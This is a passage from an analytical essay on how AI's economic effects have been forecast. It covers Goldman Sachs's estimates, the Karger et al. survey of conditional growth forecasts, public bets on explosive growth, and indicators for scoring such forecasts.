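Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check than their total. They gave waiters and accountants a 94 percent chance of being automatable, and software developers and writers about 4 percent. Language models have turned out to be far better at code and prose than any machine is at waiting tables. The ranking was more accurate for routine office jobs such as telemarketing, which it put near the top. It failed where the researchers' view of what is hard for computers became outdated. Their method could not reveal this, because the statistical model could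 only reproduce the judgements in the 70 labels.

### Goldman Sachs's decade

Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. It also estimated that generative AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting once businesses had widely adopted it. If those ten years had begun in January 2024, productivity should now be about 4 percent higher than without AI, eight times Furman's estimate.

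The bank's timetable was slower. In November 2023 its economists wrote that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027, adding 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. In 2025 they estimated that full adoption would raise labour productivity by about 15 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 1.4 points a year, so their estimate of the gain's size had hardly changed. Their later statements are mostly about when the gain will come. A forecast that fixes the size of a gain but not its starting date is hard to refute, and readers who remember only the 1.5 points will expect the gain too soon. Outsiders will be able to check the 2027 date first.

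### A bet on the decade

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who doubts that recent inventions can match electricity or the combustion engine. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

He is ahead because, at Furman's figure of 2.1 percent a year, productivity has made about four-fifths of the required gain in two-thirds of the time. It needs to grow by only about 1.2 percent a year through the end of 2029, close to its weak pace in the 2010s.

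But a forecast tests a theory about AI only if the outcome would have been different without AI, so the bet provides little evidence about AI, even though AI was part of Brynjolfsson's reason for making it. Without the half-point that Furman credits to AI, the average so far would fall from 2.1 percent to about 2.0, and Brynjolfsson would still be ahead. He may turn out to be right about the number because of factors such as business formation and job-switching after the pandemic.

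### A long delay or a low ceiling

Small effects after four years fit both Acemoglu's low forecast and Brynjolfsson's view that firms have yet to reorganise around AI. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Acemoglu, who finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", and Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive ones. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune in May 2026, compare the present with the mid-1990s, when a boom had started but the statistics did not yet show it. Chad Syverson, who helped devise the productivity J-curve, still treats the size and duration of any AI acceleration as open questions in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026).

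The record so far counts heavily against forecasts that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but it barely helps to distinguish a delayed boom from a low ceiling. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave equal odds to a fast boom, a delayed boom and a low ceiling, and thought the chance of seeing only small effects by 2026 was 20 percent under the fast boom, 95 percent under the delayed boom and 100 percent under the low ceiling. Having seen only small effects, the forecaster should now put 9 percent on the fast boom, 44 percent on the delayed boom and 47 percent on the low ceiling.

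National productivity figures will be slow to show which forecasts are right. If productivity growth varies from year to year by about 1.2 points for reasons unrelated to AI, distinguishing an AI effect of *d* points a year from this noise with reasonable confidence takes about (2 × 1.2 / *d*)² years. That means three years for Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, six for a gain of one point, and more than a thousand for Acemoglu's 0.07. Furman's best guess is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent. Even if he is right and the rise started today, the national figures would not clearly show it until about 2032. The figures can reveal a boom, but they could never confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because a permanently small effect would look the same as a large one that has yet to arrive.

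Comparisons between firms and between workers should help tell the two views apart sooner. Federal Reserve staff suggested in July 2026 that economists track signs of whether AI still mostly affects investment or is starting to affect jobs and productivity (Federal Reserve, 2026). The two views lead to different predictions about several of these signs.

| Measure | If gains are delayed | If the ceiling is low | Latest evidence |
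|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that have reorganised around AI | They pull further ahead each year | They stay close to similar firms | Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have large gains |
| Pay and hours of heavy users | A difference appears after some years | No difference appears | Within 2% of zero in Denmark, to the end of 2024 |
| Time saved on a given task | It keeps growing as models and habits improve | It levels off | About 8% a year in Merali's experiments |
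| Executives' reports of gains | Measured gains catch up with them | The two stay apart | Measured gains still lag |
| Data-centre spending | AI's customers come to earn enough to pay for it | Companies cut it, and the boost to GDP reverses | Still rising |

Furman told Yicai that some firms have lost productivity because they assigned many people to learn to use AI, that most have hardly started, and that the remaining 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that is accurate and other firms can copy the successful ones, it would support the delay view. If the successful firms had unusual kinds of work, such as programming, their gains will not spread far. Nobody has published the multi-year comparison needed to distinguish these two possibilities.

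People who predict a delayed productivity boom from AI should also give a deadline. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, left the question open in a February note: "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI [...] Maybe not." The boom from computers came about 14 years after the first mass-market machines, and the same interval counted from ChatGPT's release ends around 2036. Those who expect AI to spread faster than computers did should be willing to name an earlier year, and to lower their estimates if it passes without a rise in productivity.

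### Famous failures

Hardly any economic forecasts about AI have reached their target dates. Of those above, only Hinton's clearly has, so any judgment of economists as a group, or of AI companies, would rest on one case. Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts run to 2034 or later, the bet to 2029, Amodei's to 2030, and Frey and Osborne's, which is loosely dated, to 2033.

The forecasts people remember are also a poor sample. People remember Hinton's because he was famous, confident and wrong, and they rarely retell the careful forecasts that proved about right. The best-known failure in the other direction is the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that the US was already well into a productivity boom driven by information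 technology when Krugman wrote this. These two errors are useful for mocking enthusiasts or sceptics, but they don't show how likely the next forecast is to be too high or too low.

A fair test needs forecasts collected before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones. The 2022 tournament collected such forecasts for AI capability, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has now done the same for the economy, with predictions from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in all five groups was US growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The first target date is 2030.

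## Stating an economic forecast with its uncertainty

Two forecasters can both predict 2.5 percent growth while disagreeing about AI. One might expect AI progress to stall, while the other expects very capable AI that firms are slow to use. If growth turns out to be 5 percent, the first may have been wrong about the technology and the second about the economy, but a reader can't tell which mistake a forecaster made from the growth forecast alone. A *conditional forecast*, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens, separates beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 2026 survey by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, contains the fullest set of such forecasts so far.

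### Asking about AI and the economy separately

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 in policy research. Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

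- *Slow*: AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can cut years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

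AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of those abilities. Respondents then forecast economic growth and other outcomes based on everything they believed, and made separate forecasts assuming each scenario.

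| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects economic growth two decades later to be only one percentage point above the all-things-considered forecast. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason, usually giving electricity or the personal computer as the example. Others mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

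The median forecasts come with wide uncertainty. In the rapid case, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth is 1 to 7 percent in 2045–2049 and 1.2 to 5.5 percent in 2025–2029. The 2025–2029 range overlaps so much with the all-things-considered range of 1 to 4 percent that growth of 3 percent would be almost no evidence of which scenario had occurred.

The near-term figures look low partly because they cover growth only up to the end of 2029, a year before the date the scenarios describe. Even an economy on track for the rapid scenario might have had little time to respond by then. This explanation doesn't apply to the figures for the late 2040s.

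The sample is also a weakness. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for bias if people with particular views on AI were more likely to accept the invitation.

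### From three scenarios to one number

To combine conditional forecasts, a forecaster multiplies the growth rate in each scenario by its probability and adds the results. The average economist gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

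This matches the 2.5 percent that economists gave when asked directly. The table varies one belief at a time. When the probability of rapid progress rises, the other two probabilities shrink in proportion.

| Belief | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' answers | 14% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Rapid progress twice as likely | 28% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress certain | 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
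| Much larger effect | 14% | 15% | 4.1% |
| Twice as likely and much larger effect | 28% | 15% | 5.9% |

These economists' growth forecast would rise less if they became certain of rapid AI progress than if they kept their current view of AI but came to believe that rapid progress meant 15 percent growth. Benchmarks provide evidence about how likely rapid progress is, but almost none about how much growth it would bring. Consistent with this, members of a related panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

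The calculation treats medians as if they were means, which is harmless in the first row but misleading in the fourth. With a 14 percent chance of 15 percent growth, the mean is 4.1 percent, but the median stays at about 2.6 percent, given the spread economists reported for the other two scenarios. Growth of 4.1 percent isn't a likely outcome there. A forecaster should say whether a headline figure is the mean or the median, because a central bank planning for the typical year would want the median and an investor exposed to the boom would want the mean. Publishing the scenarios themselves would be better.

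### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, economists and AI insiders would forecast similar growth if they agreed on how good AI will become. If he is right, better capability forecasts would resolve most of the disagreement.

Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting up the variance in their respondents' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, both for the rapid scenario and overall, and worked out what these implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Pooling the distributions gives a total variance, which has two parts: how much growth varies within a scenario, and how much average growth differs between scenarios. Each part divides again into the uncertainty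 that individuals have in their own minds and the disagreement between them. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the shares are:

| Source of variance | Individuals' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly four-fifths of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what growth would be even if they knew how AI had turned out. Almost all the disagreement between economists is about AI's economic effects rather than how fast AI advances. The pattern also holds for the late 2040s. It is stronger for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance and disagreement about pace for 0.2 percent.

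The 0.3 percent does not mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. These differences barely affect the growth forecasts because economists expect rapid progress to make little difference to growth. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *D* is the gap in average growth between the rapid case and the rest, not knowing which case will happen adds a variance of

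*p* × (1 − *p*) × *D*².

The published shares imply a *D* of about one percentage point. If every economist expected 15 percent growth in the rapid case, *D* would be nearly 13 points, and its square would be about 170 times as large as it is now. The same spread of opinion about the pace of AI would then produce roughly three times as much variance as disagreement about effects does now, and Cunningham would be right about these economists.

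The decomposition therefore depends on the modest effects that economists already expect, and it can't by itself explain why they differ from people who expect 20 or 30 percent growth. Comparing economists with AI experts is more informative. The two groups gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, 61 and 62 percent respectively, but in the rapid case the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s and the AI experts expected 5.3 percent. That disagreement seems to be about economics. But the AI experts in the survey were far less bullish than the insiders in Cunningham's collection, so the comparison doesn't show how the most bullish people would have answered.

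Karger and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured different AI systems. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one of them may have imagined AI far beyond its description. The decomposition would then misclassify a difference about capability as one about economics. The researchers think this effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Second, the survey form prominently displayed past growth rates, and respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to them. Showing half the respondents a form without the history would have measured this effect.

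Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that the two sides start from different beliefs that have little to do with AI. Many economists in the survey started from historical growth rates and thought that predicting a departure from them required strong evidence. Someone who starts from the Industrial Revolution, when growth did change pace, needs less evidence. More benchmarks or better adoption surveys would do little to resolve a disagreement of that kind.

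### A bet on 15 percent growth

A forecaster can also agree with someone else on how to score a prediction. In August 2026, five people agreed to the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on a burst of growth by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, official US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly level reached at least a year earlier. Using this earlier peak as the baseline keeps recoveries from recessions from counting as fast growth. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 a year later, it would have grown by nearly 16 percent in that year but would be only 4 percent above the peak.

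Other clauses settle possible disputes in advance. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate of that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the data series disappears, a neutral arbiter decides. The stakes rise with consumer prices. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), a November description of the bet also included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other, with larger sums for Moll.

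At four to one, the bet pays on average for anyone on the fast-growth side who thinks the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent, and for anyone on the other side who thinks it is below. Accepting the bet therefore shows only a limit on each person's estimate. Moll regards double-digit growth as extremely unlikely, but could have accepted these terms while believing the chance was 19 percent. The limit is also imprecise. Somebody who gave a burst of growth a 25 percent chance might sensibly refuse the bet, because $40,000 may matter less to the winner in an economy that has just grown by 15 percent, and a winner can't collect after an AI catastrophe.

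The result could be much stronger evidence for one side than for the other. Suppose one person puts the chance of a burst at 40 percent and a sceptic puts it at 2 percent. A burst is 20 times as likely on the first view as on the sceptic's. A 2033 without a burst would be only mild evidence for the sceptic, because that outcome is just 1.6 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.98 / 0.60). Growth of 12 percent would also count in the sceptics' favour, though it would be far above Moll's baseline of 4 to 5 percent. Even the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model could fall just short of the threshold, since 15 percent growth in total output is about 14.4 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent.

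Older bets handle some of these problems differently. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one in which Matthew Barnett, a co-author of the GATE model, wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak before 2043. The energy condition guards against output statistics that miss what AI produces. The stakes, again at four to one, are holdings in a stock-market fund, which would keep more of their value in a boom than cash would.

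The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, accepts a looser test. Karnofsky can win if Caplan judges it plausible that world output has passed a threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Such a rule can count gains that GDP leaves out, but it works only between people who trust each other.

### Indicators to name in advance

A forecast for 2033 is of little use if nobody can check it before 2034. Economists in the survey also made conditional forecasts of things other than growth, and these can be checked earlier.

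| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Recent level | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment rate | | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

An indicator helps to show which scenario is occurring if it differs between scenarios by more than it varies for other reasons. Assisted work hours would help because they are three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Unemployment differs by only one percentage point, and an ordinary recession can raise it by more than that, so it would be less useful.

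Forecasting several indicators also lets an economist check whether the forecasts are consistent. Over five years, annual productivity growth of 3.2 percent instead of 2.0 makes output per hour about 6 percent higher. The share of work hours assisted by AI is 16 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. If the extra output came only from those additional hours, each would produce about 37 percent more, which is close to the gains people made with the chatbots of 2023. That seems low for AI that surpasses people at most tasks, especially since some of the extra output would come from AI working on its own. The check is rough because the figures are medians from different questions, but an economist who found this mismatch in their own forecast would have to explain it or revise the forecast.

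Cunningham sorts the available data into capability, the productivity gain from using AI, adoption, the tasks people use AI for, and economic effects. These categories roughly follow the steps from a test score to a growth rate, and a forecaster can name an indicator for each step. The last column below gives examples of results that should lead someone who expects double-digit growth in the early 2030s to lower their forecast. The thresholds are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

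| Step | Indicator | Latest figure | Result that should lower a high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting and extending the trend | METR's time horizon at 50% and 80% success | About 40 hours at 50% | Doubling time returns to seven months or more |
| Real work | Remote Labor Index, with the same tools and human judges | 41.3% | Little change by 2028 while benchmark scores keep rising |
| Saving per task | Time saved in randomised trials, including time for review | 4% to 18% for METR's developers | Below 20% with the models of 2028 |
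| Uptake | Share of all work done with AI | About 1.4% in mid-2026, by one estimate | Below 5% at the end of 2027 |
| Rest of the economy | Labour productivity growth, averaged over three years | 2.1% in the latest year | Still close to 2% at the end of 2029 |

The 5 percent threshold for uptake comes from Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which the share of work done with AI would pass 5 percent around the end of 2027 if it grew at a steady rate. No official survey yet measures that share directly, so a forecaster should also name the survey they will use as a proxy.

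To test the claim that AI will speed up invention, which these indicators don't cover, Cunningham suggests watching measures of technical efficiency that have improved regularly for decades, such as transistor density, crop yields and data compression. If AI is making research more productive, many of these measures should start to improve faster, and do so before employment changes. He also cites an argument that inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. These rates had not risen when he wrote in October 2025. They are a weaker sign than the efficiency measures because many other things affect them.

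Naming an indicator for every step lets readers see where a wrong forecast failed. If time horizons keep doubling and the Remote Labor Index approaches 100 percent while assisted hours stay near 8 percent, the error was about adoption. If assisted hours rise to 24 percent and productivity doesn't change, the error was about the saving per task or about bottlenecks.

### Signs of a badly stated forecast

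Many published statements about AI and growth can't be scored at all, usually for one of a few reasons.

- The statement has no number. The Clark Center's poll of economists asked whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. Two economists who both expect an extra half a point could answer differently, and no outcome would show which of them was right.
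- The number has no clear unit. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but a single doubling over the decade would take only about 7 percent a year.
- The clock starts at an event that nobody has defined, as in Goldman Sachs's forecast.
- A scenario loses its label, as happened when Anthropic's $44 trillion path appeared in the news as a forecast.
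- The forecaster gives a range but not how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. "Growth of 5 to 10 percent is possible" is compatible with any result.

A precise forecast is also flawed if it doesn't state the conditions it depends on. "Growth will average 2.5 percent to 2030" is easy to check, but it could turn out correct because two errors cancelled out, for example if AI progressed faster than expected and firms adopted it more slowly.

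To use invented numbers, a better statement might give a 30 percent chance that, by the end of 2029, human judges accept at least 90 percent of AI's work on the Remote Labor Index. If that happens, US growth would be forecast to average 4 percent a year in 2030–2034, with an 80 percent chance of falling between 2 and 8 percent. If it doesn't, the forecast would be 2.2 percent, with an 80 percent chance of falling between 1 and 3.5 percent. Anyone could score the first part in early 2030 and the growth forecast in 2035.

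However carefully it is worded, a conditional forecast can be scored only if its scenario happens, so most of the forecasts in the survey will never be tested. If AI progress is moderate, nobody will learn whether economists were right to expect 3.3 percent growth from rapid progress, the forecast that people who extrapolate AI capabilities dispute most.
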